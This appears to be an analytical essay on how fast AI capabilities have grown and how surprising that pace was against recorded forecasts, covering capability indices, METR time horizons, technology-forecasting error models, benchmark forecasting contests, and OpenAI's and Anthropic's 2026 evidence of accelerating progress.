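Here c is the model's capability, d the benchmark's difficulty, and s how sharply scores rise with capability. A model scores 50 percent when its capability equals the benchmark's difficulty. Two models that never took the same test can still be compared through other models that share tests with each of them. Epoch AI uses this method, with rescaled numbers, for its Epoch Capabilities Index.

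On the original scale, the best models improved by 0.55 units a year, with a 95 percent interval from 0.45 to 0.67. In the same growth accounting, compute growing 4.1 times a year contributes 0.168 × ln 4.1, or about 0.24 units, and better methods contribute about 0.30. These add up to roughly the measured rate because the contribution from methods is calculated as a residual. The split between them is more informative but less certain, because it depends on k. Methods account for about half the progress with the k from Llama 2 and about 70 percent with the k from Llama 3.1.

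A single straight line may not describe the whole period. Ho, Denain and colleagues fitted a line with one change of slope. The best fit put the change in April 2024, with growth of 0.35 units a year before it and 0.69 after. However, the same procedure falsely detected an acceleration 38 percent of the time in simulated data that had none. Epoch AI, in *AI capabilities progress has sped up*, also finds faster growth after April 2024, at about 15 points a year on the rescaled index. Its September 2026 update gives 14 points a year since September 2024. According to Epoch, GPT-5 scored 150 on the index in August 2025 and GPT-6 Astra scored 167 in September 2026.

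The index has no natural unit, so a 15-point rise at one level may not mean the same as a 15-point rise at another. It also reduces each model to one number, which hides differences between its abilities. Claude models, for example, did better than predicted on a coding benchmark and worse on one that involves images. Evaluators also give models different tools and amounts of time to reason, which affects their scores.

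METR, a non-profit that tests AI models, uses a plainer unit called the time horizon. This is the length of task, measured by the time a skilled person needs, that a model completes in half of its attempts. *Time Horizon 1.1* (METR, January 2026) put GPT-4 at 3.5 minutes and GPT-5 at 214 minutes. That is nearly six doublings in the 29 months between the two releases, or one about every five months. The horizon doubled about every 196 days since 2019, and every 89 days since 2024. METR later corrected its method, which lowered the values for recent models by up to 20 percent. *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* (UK AI Security Institute, May 2026) found that the horizon at 80 percent success doubled every 4.2 months.

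Ho, Denain and colleagues found that capability on their scale explains 85 percent of the variation in the logarithm of the time horizon. By their conversion, a gain of 0.55 units a year doubles the time horizon about every four months. The fall in pretraining loss cannot account for this growth by itself. If errors per step fell only as fast as the reducible loss, by 38 percent a year, the longest task a model could complete half the time would become 1.6 times as long each year, whereas doubling every four months makes it 8 times as long. The difference must come from errors on the relevant steps falling faster than the average loss, from models catching their own mistakes, or from post-training and longer reasoning.

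METR's tasks are now too short to measure the newest models reliably. In *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* (May 2026), METR calls measurements above 16 hours unreliable, and Claude Mythos Preview had already reached at least 16 hours. The time horizon also doesn't account for the cost of each attempt. Ord suggests that the cost of running AI agents on these tasks may be growing even faster than the tasks' length. If so, part of the trend comes from spending more on each attempt.

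## How to tell a surprising rate from a surprising trend

Whether this pace is surprising depends on how likely people thought it was beforehand. Someone who made no forecast may still feel astonished, but nobody can check that feeling against a recorded prediction.

The statement that AI has improved surprisingly fast combines two claims. One is that models kept improving at all, and the other is that they improved at a particular speed. A forecaster can be right about one and wrong about the other, and the rules of probability separate them:

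P(trend and rate) = P(trend) × P(rate given trend)

Here "trend" means that the chosen measure keeps improving over the period, and "rate" means that it improves at least as fast as it actually did. The words "at least" are needed because any exact speed is very unlikely, so every outcome would otherwise count as a surprise.

Surprise in bits is the negative base-2 logarithm of the probability. A fair coin landing heads carries one bit, and each further bit halves the probability. Logarithms turn products into sums, so the total surprise is the surprise from the trend plus the surprise from the rate.

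| | Forecaster A | Forecaster B |
|---|---|---|
| P(trend) | 0.9 | 0.2 |
| P(rate given trend) | 0.05 | 0.5 |
| P(trend and rate) | 0.045 | 0.10 |
| Surprise from the trend | 0.15 bits | 2.3 bits |
| Surprise from the rate | 4.3 bits | 1.0 bit |
| Total | 4.5 bits | 3.3 bits |

Both forecasters are surprised, but they have different assumptions to reconsider. Forecaster A expected progress but misjudged its speed, while Forecaster B expected progress to stop and was not much surprised by its speed once it continued.

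A single large surprise doesn't prove that someone forecasts badly. Even when a forecaster's probabilities are accurate, outcomes given a 5% chance will happen about once in 20 times. Several misses are stronger evidence, though less so if they share a cause, such as one new model that does well on every test.

A forecaster can get the rate wrong by misjudging either the scaling curve or how quickly developers increase data and compute. Theories of scaling are a reason to give the trend a high probability, but none of them implies a yearly rate of improvement.

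### How far steady trends usually stray

Many graphs of AI progress have a logarithmic vertical axis, on which a straight line means a constant percentage gain. A quantity that starts at 1 and doubles every year reaches 32 after five years. Someone who thinks the line shows a constant amount added each year sees a gain of 1 in the first year and expects the quantity to reach 6 after five years. Each later year then surprises them more, although the trend has not changed.

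Steady percentage improvement is common outside AI. *Statistical Basis for Predicting Technological Progress* (Nagy, Farmer and colleagues, 2013) tested several proposed laws on the costs of 62 technologies, from beer and aluminium to transistors. It fitted each law to the data before various past dates and compared the forecasts with the costs that followed. Wright's law, also called the experience curve, gave the best forecasts. It makes cost a power law of the total number of units ever produced. Moore's law, which in its general form means that cost falls by a constant percentage each year, was close behind. Computer hardware improved faster than most of the other technologies but followed the same kind of curve.

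Moore's law and Wright's law perform similarly because production usually grows exponentially. If cost falls as e^(−at), as in Moore's law, and total production grows as e^(gt), then cost is proportional to production raised to the power −a/g, which is Wright's law. *How well do experience curves predict technological progress?* (2017) found that the two laws' forecasts usually err in the same direction and by a similar amount. In AI, loss likewise follows a power law in compute, and compute grows exponentially with time.

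Even a steady trend strays from its line. Farmer and Lafond (2015), in *How predictable is technological progress?*, worked out by how much. In their model, the logarithm of the cost changes each year by a fixed amount μ plus a random shock with standard deviation K. The shocks are permanent, so a good year lowers the starting point for every later year. A forecaster estimates μ from the last m years and extends the line τ years ahead. The expected squared error, on the logarithmic scale, is

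K² · (τ + τ²/m)

The term τ comes from shocks that accumulate after the forecast is made, and τ²/m comes from the error in estimating μ, which the forecaster repeats in every year of the forecast. The two terms are equal when the forecast covers as many years as the record. If the forecaster must also estimate K from the same m years, the expected error grows by a factor of (m − 1)/(m − 3) when errors are measured in units of the estimated K.

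Farmer and Lafond tested this on 53 technologies, using 6,391 forecasts of up to 20 years. The squared errors grew with time as the formula predicts, but they were about twice the predicted size because good years tended to follow good years, and bad years followed bad. Once the model allowed for this, its predictions matched well. Solar panel prices had fallen by about 10 percent a year, and the model gave a roughly 5 percent chance that they would be no lower in 2030 than in 2013. That outcome would therefore be a surprise of 4.3 bits, while a lower price would be a surprise of less than 0.1 bits.

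Technologies that improve faster also stray further from their trends. Across the 53 technologies, K was roughly 0.02 plus 0.76 times the yearly rate of improvement. The table uses this fitted relation as a rough guide for a measure that has doubled every year for five years, with the trend extended for four more. It also includes the allowance for runs of good and bad years and assumes normally distributed errors.

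| Actual doubling time | Improvement over four years | Chance of this speed or faster | Surprise from the rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 12 months | 16 times | 50% | 1.0 bit |
| 8 months | 64 times | 23% | 2.1 bits |
| 6 months | 256 times | 7% | 3.9 bits |
| 4 months | 4,096 times | 0.1% | 9.5 bits |

A doubling time that shrinks from a year to eight months is within the ordinary range, even though the final result is four times the forecast. If it shrinks to four months, the old trend is a poor description of what happened. The longer record of a mature technology would narrow the ranges.

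The forecasts are not consistently too optimistic or too pessimistic. Farmer and Lafond found that progress was slightly slower than forecast at horizons beyond about 11 years. But *Quantitative Technology Forecasting* (2024), a review of such methods, describes a 2021 comparison on six energy technologies in which every method tended to underestimate how fast costs fell.

### AI compared with other technologies

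The same data give a rough idea of how surprising AI progress would be to someone who knew only the history of technology. Farmer and Lafond began with 66 technologies and found statistically significant improvement in 53. Taken at face value, this means a new technology has a 0.80 probability of improving steadily, so the trend carries only 0.3 bits of surprise.

To compare AI's rate of improvement with that of other technologies, the quantity to use is the cost of reaching a fixed level of performance. The lower estimates of the yearly gain in algorithmic efficiency range from Patel and Han's 1.57 times to Ho and Besiroglu's 2.7. Hardware also improves by a factor of 1.4 a year, so the cost falls by a factor of 2.2 to 3.8 a year. In Farmer and Lafond's data, costs fell by a yearly factor of about 2.3 for DNA sequencing, 1.8 for hard disks, 1.6 for transistors and 1.1 for solar panels.

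Even the lowest of these estimates for AI is therefore faster than 52 of the 53 improving technologies, and a frequency of 1 in 53 corresponds to 5.7 bits of surprise. But most of the 53 are chemicals and metals, which few people would choose as a guide to software. If we compare AI only with DNA sequencing and the four kinds of computer and electronic hardware, one of the five was as fast as the lowest estimate for AI, so the surprise is only 2.3 bits. The rate is more surprising than the trend in both comparisons.

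This comparison is most useful before a technology has its own track record. Once AI had improved quickly for several years, forecasters had good reason to start from that record instead, and further progress at the same speed would have been much less surprising.

### The curve that did not bend

By 2020, people working on AI had seen a few years of scaling results, and many still doubted that the trend would continue. In *The Scaling Hypothesis*, Branwen (2020) describes his own surprise at GPT-3. Results from several large models had suggested to him that the curves were starting to bend, and that by 100 billion parameters it might be hard to justify scaling further. GPT-3 was well past that size and stayed on the curve. His surprise was therefore about the trend, but we can't measure it in bits because he hadn't given a probability beforehand.

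Branwen then used OpenAI's fitted formula to put GPT-3's loss at about 1.73 and calculated that a successor with a thousand times the compute would reach about 1.24. The formula lets loss fall toward zero, so it exaggerates the gains at large scale. Branwen did not predict when a model would be trained with that much compute, and he wrote that he did not know what abilities it would have. *Extrapolating GPT-N performance* attempted the harder task of predicting abilities by projecting benchmark scores from the eight sizes of GPT-3 to larger models.

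Branwen predicted other developers' behaviour less well. He thought it unlikely that many organisations would change their research approach, let alone start an arms race, because he believed they lacked OpenAI's confidence in scaling. Five months after GPT-3's release, he noted that no other model had come near its size. But in *Scaling hypothesis revisited*, he reported that by 2022 several organisations had built their own versions, and DeepMind and Google Brain were prioritising scaling. Someone who shared both of his views in 2020 would have expected the curve to continue but would still have been surprised by the yearly rate of improvement, because budgets grew so quickly.

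Branwen also complained in 2022 that critics had begun to call the gains from larger models "boringly obvious". Without a written forecast, it is easy to exaggerate how predictable an event was. Patel (2023) makes a related complaint in *Will scaling work?* about sceptics who explained GPT-4's performance as a kind of lookup table that would never generalise. He writes that none of them had put that explanation on record beforehand.

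Supporters of scaling can make the same mistake. Branwen says that the past decade was easy to predict for anyone who listened to the right people, such as the roboticist Hans Moravec. In 1998, Moravec predicted that cheap computers powerful enough to rival a human brain would arrive in the 2020s. The forecast was impressive, but many people were making predictions about AI, and a reader could not have known that Moravec was the one to believe. His success therefore does not show that people in 1998 should have thought the outcome likely.

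### Was GPT-3 on trend?

A public dispute between Eliezer Yudkowsky, the founder of MIRI, and Paul Christiano, a former OpenAI researcher, shows that how surprising AI progress looks depends heavily on the measure. Christiano expected AI to change gradually enough for people to extrapolate from past trends. He thought GPT-3 mainly showed that a trend had continued where pessimists had expected it to break. Yudkowsky replied that people can't tell from smooth graphs of loss when important abilities will appear.

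One participant plotted language models' results on the Penn Treebank and found GPT-3 only one or two years ahead of the trend line. By that measure, the trend was unsurprising and the rate only mildly surprising. But GPT-3 could also do arithmetic and learn a new task from a few examples in its prompt, and the graph gave no way to predict when either ability would appear. Branwen joined the discussion and challenged the other side to name anyone who had predicted in 2018 how large a model would need to be to have these abilities.

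Both sides could be right because they were talking about different things. A forecast of perplexity can't be judged by how well a model does arithmetic. People who switch between the two measures after seeing the results can make almost any result look expected or unexpected. No one in the dispute produced an earlier forecast of GPT-3's abilities, so it could not settle who had been more surprised by them.

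Christiano and Yudkowsky did later agree on a question that could be scored. *IMO challenge bet with Eliezer* records their probabilities that an AI would be able to win gold at the International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for school students, by the end of 2025. Christiano gave less than 8 percent and Yudkowsky more than 16 percent. In July 2025, OpenAI and Google DeepMind both announced gold-medal scores on that year's problems.

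If those results met the terms, the outcome carried at least 3.6 bits of surprise for Christiano and at most 2.6 for Yudkowsky. Christiano had expected AI to get better at mathematics, so he misjudged the rate. But if Yudkowsky's probability was close to 16 percent, he also thought the outcome was quite unlikely. A one-bit difference favors Yudkowsky's forecast by two to one, which is modest evidence for his wider view that important abilities arrive in jumps.

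### Contests on test scores

The clearest early record comes from a forecasting contest that Jacob Steinhardt, a researcher at Berkeley, set up in August 2021. He paid forecasters on the platform Hypermind for accurate probability distributions of the best scores on four benchmarks in each of the next four Junes. The benchmarks included MMLU and MATH, a set of mathematics competition problems on which the best score at the time was 6.9 percent.

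*AI forecasting one year in* (Steinhardt, 2022) reports that forecasters expected a score of 12.7 percent on MATH by June 2022, but the actual score was 50.3 percent. The MMLU result was also far outside the range they had considered likely. They correctly expected both scores to rise but were badly wrong about how fast. Steinhardt had thought their MATH forecasts were too high.

The size of the forecast error depends on the scale used to measure progress. Scores on MATH improved 7.5 times as much as forecast in percentage points, and 3.9 times as much on a log-odds scale, which suits an S-shaped curve better. The error is still very large, but about half of the apparent excess came from using percentage points.

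Steinhardt also asked whether the forecasters had done a poor job. Hypermind's software limited how wide a distribution they could enter on some questions, which could have made their ranges too narrow. But he had separately paid Samotsvety, a group with a strong record, to forecast the MATH score for 2026 without that limit. The 50.3 percent reached in 2022 was at about the 75th percentile of their 2026 forecast. Because a record score cannot fall, their forecast implied a probability of at most 25 percent that the record would reach that level by 2022. The result was therefore at least 2 bits of surprise, and presumably much more.

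There were reasons to expect a jump, though. Almost all the gain came from one model, Google's Minerva, whose results appeared on the day the contest closed. If they had appeared a day later, the forecasters would have looked far more accurate. A commenter on Steinhardt's post pointed out that few people had yet tried hard to do well on MATH, so the forecasts should have been wide. On LAMBADA, an earlier language test, the best score rose from 7.3 to 49 percent within a year. In Farmer and Lafond's formula, m was tiny, so even a small error in the estimated rate could make the forecast badly wrong.

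In July 2022, Steinhardt recorded his own forecasts for the following year, and *AI forecasting two years in* gives the results. The best MATH score in June 2023 was 69.6 percent, at the 41st percentile of his forecast distribution, and the MMLU score was at the 66th. Forecasts on the public site Metaculus did about as well as his. The Hypermind forecasts covered the MATH result this time but missed the MMLU result again.

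Steinhardt had also written down his reasons, so he could check whether he had been right by luck. He had correctly expected larger models to drive much of the gain, but had forgotten that developers would also train them on more text. After a year of fast progress, forecasters had a better estimate of the rate, and those who used it were no longer surprised.

Karger and colleagues at the Forecasting Research Institute ran a tournament in 2022 with AI experts and superforecasters, people with a strong general forecasting record. In the first round, the superforecasters gave a 5 percent chance that the MATH score would exceed 55 percent in 2024. The score passed that level by June 2023, so the result carried at least 4.3 bits of surprise for them. By the final round, the AI experts' median forecast for 2024 was 80 percent. Some of their advantage may have come from hearing about Minerva in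 time.

### Forecasts with known compute

Forecasting is easier when the forecaster already knows how much compute a model will use. Patel quotes the GPT-4 technical report, in which OpenAI says it predicted the model's performance from runs that used at most a ten-thousandth of its compute. That forecast was of the final loss. The 0.1 percent in Lockwood's notes comes from a separate forecast in the same report, of scores on a coding test.

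This was a demanding test of the trend. With the corrected Chinchilla exponent, ten thousand times the compute reduces the reducible loss to about a fifth, a large enough change for a bend in the curve to show. The evidence would be stronger if OpenAI had published the forecast before the result. The forecast's success is not evidence about whether the yearly rate was surprising, because OpenAI chose how much compute to use.

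### Later forecasts, and those that were too fast

More recent forecasters have come closer. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* compares the median answers in a survey with the actual outcomes. The table shows some of these figures beside the 2022 results from Steinhardt's contest.

| Benchmark | Year | Central forecast | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| MATH | 2022 | 12.7% | 50.3% |
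| MMLU | 2022 | 57.1% | 68% |
| Cybench (cybersecurity exercises) | 2025 | 62% | 82% |
| OSWorld (simple computer tasks) | 2025 | 60% | 72.6% |
| FrontierMath (very hard mathematics) | 2025 | 40% | 40.7% |

The survey's forecasters expected large gains, and these mostly happened. Measured from OSWorld's starting score of 24.5 percent, the actual gain was about a third larger than forecast. The forecasts were almost exactly right for FrontierMath and close for RE-Bench, which tests AI research tasks. Only the Cybench forecast was far off, by 20 percentage points. Calculating the surprise in bits requires knowing how wide a range each forecaster allowed, as well as how far the central forecast fell short.

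At least one forecast for 2026 has again underestimated the pace of progress. Planned Obsolescence's *Hurtling through 2026* (2026) reviews predictions its author made in mid-January. By early March, the forecast for the time horizon on software tasks already seemed clearly too conservative. The author also came to think AI had disproved a prediction that it would not get a paper into a top mathematics journal, but found the case ambiguous on closer examination.

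Some forecasts have overestimated progress. In Steinhardt's contest, forecasters expected 70.4 percent accuracy by June 2022 on a version of the image test CIFAR-10 that uses pictures altered to fool the model, but progress was somewhat slower. Progress on the contest's fourth benchmark, recognising actions in video, was somewhat faster than forecast, though. Steinhardt and Metaculus both slightly overestimated results on MATH in 2023. Enthusiasm can also mislead a technology's experts for a long time. Farmer and Lafond cite forecasts of the cost of nuclear power in the United States that were too low by roughly a factor of three for several decades.

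Forecasters have therefore tended to underestimate AI, mostly its rate of improvement, but their forecasts don't cover a fair sample of all progress. Researchers tend to write new benchmarks that current models fail, and developers then work on raising the scores. Scores near zero have a lot of room to rise, so forecasts for these benchmarks are more likely to miss a jump than forecasts for slower-moving problems such as resistance to altered images, which fewer forecasting contests have included.

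## Testing for a change of pace: the loss figures OpenAI published

Most of these forecasts concern benchmark scores, which reflect both pretraining and everything developers do afterwards. For years outsiders could not separate the two for the leading models, because developers rarely published their pretraining losses. In November 2026 OpenAI released the losses of its models since GPT-3.5, which had begun to fall much faster that year. These figures can be used to test whether the rate of improvement changed.

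### Abilities at each level of loss

Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, wrote the post that accompanied the figures. The figures show the loss of each base model, meaning the model after pretraining and before post-training. OpenAI measured the loss on a fixed sample of its own code that it keeps out of the training data. Code is more predictable than prose, so these losses are far lower than Chinchilla's 1.97 and cannot be compared with it. The table lists the losses that Pachocki singles out, with the perplexity calculated from each.

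| Loss | Perplexity | Model | Ability that Pachocki links to it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.99 | 2.69 | GPT-3.5 | Fluent conversation |
| 0.91 | 2.48 | GPT-4 | Productive use of written-out reasoning |
| Below 0.8 | Below 2.23 | Recent models | Major advances in cybersecurity and mathematics |
| 0.76 | 2.14 | Not named | Solutions to open mathematics problems |
| 0.68–0.70 | 1.97–2.01 | None yet | Unknown, but he expects major new abilities |

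OpenAI had been giving its models open mathematics problems for more than a year before one of them began to solve many in quick succession. Pachocki thinks a similar jump could happen in pretraining research, perhaps as soon as 2027.

He matched the abilities to the losses afterwards, and he acknowledges that nobody could have known in advance which ability would appear at which loss. Zvi, in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, objects that loss and mathematical ability may have improved over the same years without one causing the other. Du and colleagues' experiments give some support to the idea of thresholds, since several test scores began to rise at one particular loss. But their models all trained on the same text with the same methods, whereas OpenAI changed both between GPT-3.5 and its newest models.

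The figures also show how much the loss leaves out. Jared Kaplan, who led the 2020 scaling study and is now chief science officer at Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, replied to OpenAI in December. In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026), he published Anthropic's own loss curve and pointed out that the loss does not depend on reinforcement learning. A Chinese news summary, IT之家's *Anthropic 回应 OpenAI“AI 限速”倡议*, lists his comparison of OpenAI's losses with scores on AECI, Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index.

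| Model | Loss | AECI score |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | about 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | about 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 137 |

From GPT-4o to o3, the score rose by 22 points while the loss barely changed. GPT-4.5 had the lowest loss of the four models but only the third-highest score. A change in how fast the loss falls therefore reflects a change in pretraining, and the pace of improvement in abilities need not change at the same time.

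### What METR's fit rests on

*Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra and Denain, 2026) plots OpenAI's losses against the models' release dates and fits a line made of two straight segments. The loss fell by about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by about 0.156 a year after that, which is 7.1 times as fast. OpenAI had published losses for 13 models, and the fit leaves out OpenAI's internal model, so the two slopes are estimated from at most 13 points. The steep segment covers less than a year.

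Some of those points are probably not independent. GPT-4o and o1 have almost the same loss, which suggests OpenAI built both on the same base model or very similar ones. A long row of models with a shared base makes the flat stretch look better established than it is.

A bent line will also fit at least as well as a straight one whether or not the pace changed, because it has four adjustable numbers (a starting height, two slopes and the date of the bend) instead of two. A commenter on the LessWrong post *I'm confused by the change in the METR trend* makes this point about time horizons. The false alarms that Ho, Denain and colleagues got from simulated benchmark scores are an example of the same risk of finding a change that isn't there.

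A fairer test would hide some of the models, fit a straight line and a bent line to the rest, and see which predicts the hidden ones better. That test would have little statistical power, because there are so few models from 2026. Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated* compared straight and bent trends on four measures of ability and found no acceleration on one of them, an index based on a coding test called WeirdML, so a bend on one measure does not guarantee a bend on another.

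Still, chance is a poor explanation for OpenAI's figures. The losses given above for models from GPT-4 to o3 all lie between 0.876 and 0.91, and the later fall to 0.76 is more than three times as large as that range.

The ratio of 7.1 is less certain than the existence of a bend, because the earlier slope of 0.022 averages a fast early fall with the flat years that followed. GPT-3.5 dates from 2022 and GPT-4 from March 2023, so the fall of 0.08 between them took at most 15 months, a rate of at least 0.064 a year. The pace of 2026 is at most about 2.4 times that rate and may be no faster, but it is far more than seven times the pace of the flat years. The series looks more like a fall, a long pause and another fall than a slow trend that suddenly steepened.

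### The pause and the reports of a wall

The pause matches news reports from late 2024, which claimed that the newest large models were improving less than their developers had hoped. Many people concluded that scaling had reached its limit. The reports often mentioned scaling laws without making clear what had gone wrong. The loss might have stopped following its curve, or it might have followed the curve while useful abilities lagged behind. Or developers might have failed to complete a much larger training run, in which case nobody had tested the curve.

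OpenAI's figures confirm that improvement in the loss had stalled. Zvi notes that, apart from the larger GPT-4.5, the loss hardly changed between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, which came almost three years later. He concludes that OpenAI's progress in those years came almost entirely from post-training and reasoning models. Later models reached a much lower loss, so the irreducible loss did not cause the stall.

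Models' abilities kept improving while the loss stalled. According to Epoch AI, the best score on its index began to rise 90 percent faster in April 2024, in the middle of the pause and at about the time developers turned to reinforcement learning. In 2026, OpenAI's loss began to fall quickly, but the index kept rising at close to its previous pace. The two measures accelerated in different years, so one can't be used to date the other's acceleration.

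### Why the unknown floor matters

The significance of the fall in loss from 0.91 to 0.76 depends on the floor, and Pachocki says that OpenAI does not know the floor of its test set. If the floor is 0.5, the reducible loss fell 37 percent, from 0.41 to 0.26. If the floor is 0.7, it fell 71 percent, from 0.21 to 0.06.

The difference becomes enormous when converted into effective compute. If the reducible loss is proportional to C^(−0.18), about the corrected Chinchilla exponent, then the fall takes

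((0.91 − E) / (0.76 − E))^(1/0.18) times the effective compute.

The formula raises the ratio to the power of 1/0.18, or about 5.6, which magnifies any change in the ratio. The table applies the same formula to a further fall to 0.69, the middle of the range in which Pachocki expects major new abilities.

| Assumed floor | Reducible loss removed, 0.91 to 0.76 | Effective compute needed | Effective compute needed, 0.76 to 0.69 |
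|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 25% | 5 times | 2.5 times |
| 0.5 | 37% | 13 times | 6 times |
| 0.6 | 48% | 39 times | 24 times |
| 0.7 | 71% | about 1,100 times | impossible |

These numbers are illustrative, since nobody has published the exponent for OpenAI's code. With an exponent of 0.1 and a floor of 0.7, the fall to 0.76 would take about 280,000 times the effective compute. The last row also conflicts with Pachocki's forecast that models will pass through the range from 0.70 to 0.68, which requires a floor below 0.68.

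A high floor would make the acceleration more impressive. As the loss nears a floor, the same proportional progress lowers it by less and less, so a constant pace would look like a slowdown. OpenAI's loss instead fell faster as it got lower. The pace relative to the reducible loss therefore rose by more than the ratio of 7.1, whatever the floor is.

Compute figures for individual models would help locate the floor. If GPT-4.5 had ten times the effective compute of GPT-4, then with an exponent of 0.18 its reducible loss should have been 66 percent of GPT-4's. GPT-4's loss was 0.91 and GPT-4.5's was 0.876, which would put the floor at 0.81. Later models have gone below that, so at least one of these assumptions must be wrong. GPT-4.5 may have had less effective compute, the exponent for code may be smaller, or GPT-4.5's loss may have been higher than the scaling curve predicts. The last possibility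 would be a real failure of scaling of the kind the 2024 reports suggested, and outsiders cannot rule it out without the compute figures.

### Rival explanations of the fall in 2026

Several causes could have produced the steep segment, and they lead to different expectations about data that OpenAI has not released.

| Explanation | What should follow if it is right |
|---|---|
| Measurement artefact | The bend shrinks or disappears on other text, or with a measure that does not depend on tokens |
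| Catch-up after delayed training runs | Total progress since 2023 is near the older trend, and the fall slows once the backlog is used up |
| Better methods | New recipes reach a lower loss than old ones at the same compute, even in small runs |
| AI's help with research | The fall continues or steepens as models improve, and important design changes come from AI |

Zvi reports that Ord worries the shape of the graph is an artefact of measurement, which Zvi doubts but grants is possible. One possible cause is the tokenizer, the program that splits text into tokens. OpenAI switched to a new one with GPT-4o, and the published losses may not correct for the change. If a new tokenizer splits the same code into 5 percent fewer tokens, each token carries more information, and an equally good model has a loss per token about 5 percent higher. GPT-4o's 0.904 would then correspond to 0.859 on GPT-4's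 scale, and part of the apparent pause would be due to the new tokenizer. This would reduce the ratio between the two slopes, but it would not produce a fall that began in 2026, two years after the switch.

The test set might also explain the change of pace. OpenAI acknowledges that it is small, but every model is tested on the same code, so a sample that happens to be easy or hard affects them all. A bigger worry is that the test covers only code. If OpenAI trained its recent models on much more code, or on code that resembles its own, their loss on this sample could fall much faster than their loss on ordinary text. Pachocki left out GPT-2 and GPT-3 for a similar reason. He says their training data makes their loss on code a poor guide to their general ability. The results in mathematics suggest that the newest models also improved outside code, but they don't show that the improvement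 was sevenfold.

In *gw's Shortform*, a LessWrong thread, gw (2026) calls **catch-up** the null hypothesis and criticises METR for leaving it out. In this account, OpenAI failed to scale up pretraining for two years while its researchers kept finding improvements and its stock of computers kept growing. Around March 2026 it finished a model code-named Spud, which OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, described as two years of research coming to fruition at once. Larger runs could follow quickly because OpenAI already had the computers. gw estimates a gap of five or six months between Spud and GPT-6.2, which is enough time for a very large run, since outsiders usually estimate that one takes three to four months.

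The growth accounting allows a rough check. If training compute grows 4.1-fold a year and efficiency 2.7-fold, effective compute grows about 11-fold a year, or 1,400-fold in three years. The model with a loss of 0.76 came more than three years after GPT-4. If the exponent is 0.18 and the floor is 0.7 or lower, reaching that loss required at most 1,100 times GPT-4's effective compute. The total fall in loss since 2023 is therefore no larger than the older pace would have produced, as catch-up implies. The check fails if the floor is higher or the exponent is much smaller. It also applies industry-wide estimates to one company.

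OpenAI gives a similar explanation. In a footnote, Pachocki attributes the acceleration mostly to long-term investments in research and compute, and less to automation.

**Better methods.** This explanation overlaps with catch-up, since two years of stored-up improvements are better methods too. But a research team that has become more productive can keep making progress after a backlog would have run out. Anthropic's figures suggest that efficiency matters a great deal at the moment. According to IT之家, Kaplan discloses that most of the Claude models released in 2026 took less than 10²⁶ FLOP to train, and many took far less. 10²⁶ FLOP is only about 170 times Chinchilla's compute, yet these models are far more capable. Much of that ability comes from post-training, though, so the comparison is weak evidence of how fast pretraining methods have improved.

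The timing makes it less likely that AI's help was the main cause of the bend. A model released in February or March 2026 rests on research from 2025 and earlier, when AI systems were worse at research. METR tested six AI systems on the NanoGPT speedrun, a public contest to train a small language model to a fixed loss as fast as possible. Each system could spend up to $10,000, starting from a record that people had already optimised heavily. The Decoder's *METR introduces a new metric* reports that the apparent gains from GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1 were noise, while the newer GPT-5.5 sped up training by about 1 percent and Opus 4.8 by about 1.5 percent. METR's very uncertain estimate is that people spend roughly $2,500 for each percent.

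Those agents worked alone, and a researcher with an AI assistant may gain much more. METR (2026) also notes that the contest credits AI agents with four recent records as of April, and that methods from the contest, including the optimizer Muon, have been used in full-size models. Pachocki says AI has already made meaningful contributions to the design of OpenAI's most recent models. AI's help is therefore a weak explanation for the start of the fall but a better one for its latest part. But Naam, in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, finds that the length of real tasks AI completed inside OpenAI with 80 percent success grew far more slowly from June to October 2026 than prominent forecasts had implied.

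On present evidence, catch-up combined with better methods is the most likely explanation. It accounts for both the pause and the fall, fits the rough size of the total, and agrees with OpenAI's account of its own work.

### A second company, measured differently

METR has also studied the pace at Anthropic, with much better access. Its staff worked there from 12 August to 29 October 2026, reviewing internal data and interviewing about 15 people. The main result, quoted in The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*, is that scores on AECI have risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as they did before, with a 95 percent interval from 1.5 to 2.8. METR is confident that faster growth in training compute did not cause this.

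METR guesses that AI's help accounts for about 80 percent of the acceleration, according to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026). Taken literally, that means Anthropic would be moving at about 1.2 times its earlier pace without such help. METR is quite uncertain about this guess, and thinks other causes probably played a large part in late 2025, when the acceleration began. It gives very little weight to informal polls in which employees said that the newest internal model made them about 12 times as productive.

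Outsiders cannot check most of this. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) states that Anthropic removed a majority of the evidence that METR found most informative. In a statement reprinted in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish accepts that this makes the work harder to verify. He argues that the details are commercially sensitive and would help other developers speed up too.

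The public part of the result depends on choices in the analysis and on the index used. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that the estimate ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 across alternative methods, and falls to 1.4 when METR includes models from all developers. Todd, in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, could not get a clear account of how AECI differs from Epoch's index, but his best guess is that it contains more coding and agent tasks. Developers have concentrated on those tasks. According to Infobae, METR also warns that progress from 2023 to 2025 may have been unusually slow, which would make any return to normal look like an acceleration.

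Two writers on LessWrong have proposed other readings of the same trend. nostalgebraist, in *nostalgebraist's Shortform*, a thread that began in 2024, compares developers on Epoch's index. OpenAI's models began to improve about twice as fast in 2024, when it introduced reasoning models. Anthropic's rate of improvement didn't change until late 2025, when it rose by a similar factor. Since each company accelerated only once, Anthropic's speedup could be the benefit of large-scale reinforcement learning, arriving a year later than at OpenAI. AI assistants were not yet good enough to have caused OpenAI's speedup, so a single cause for both would be a simpler explanation.

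dprkay (2026), in *dprkay's Shortform*, redrew METR's graph and found that a single jump with the larger Mythos models, followed by a slope 1.63 times as steep as before, also matches the points well. METR had argued against a jump alone, but not against this combination. A one-time jump from a larger model would say little about next year's pace, while a steeper slope would carry over into it.

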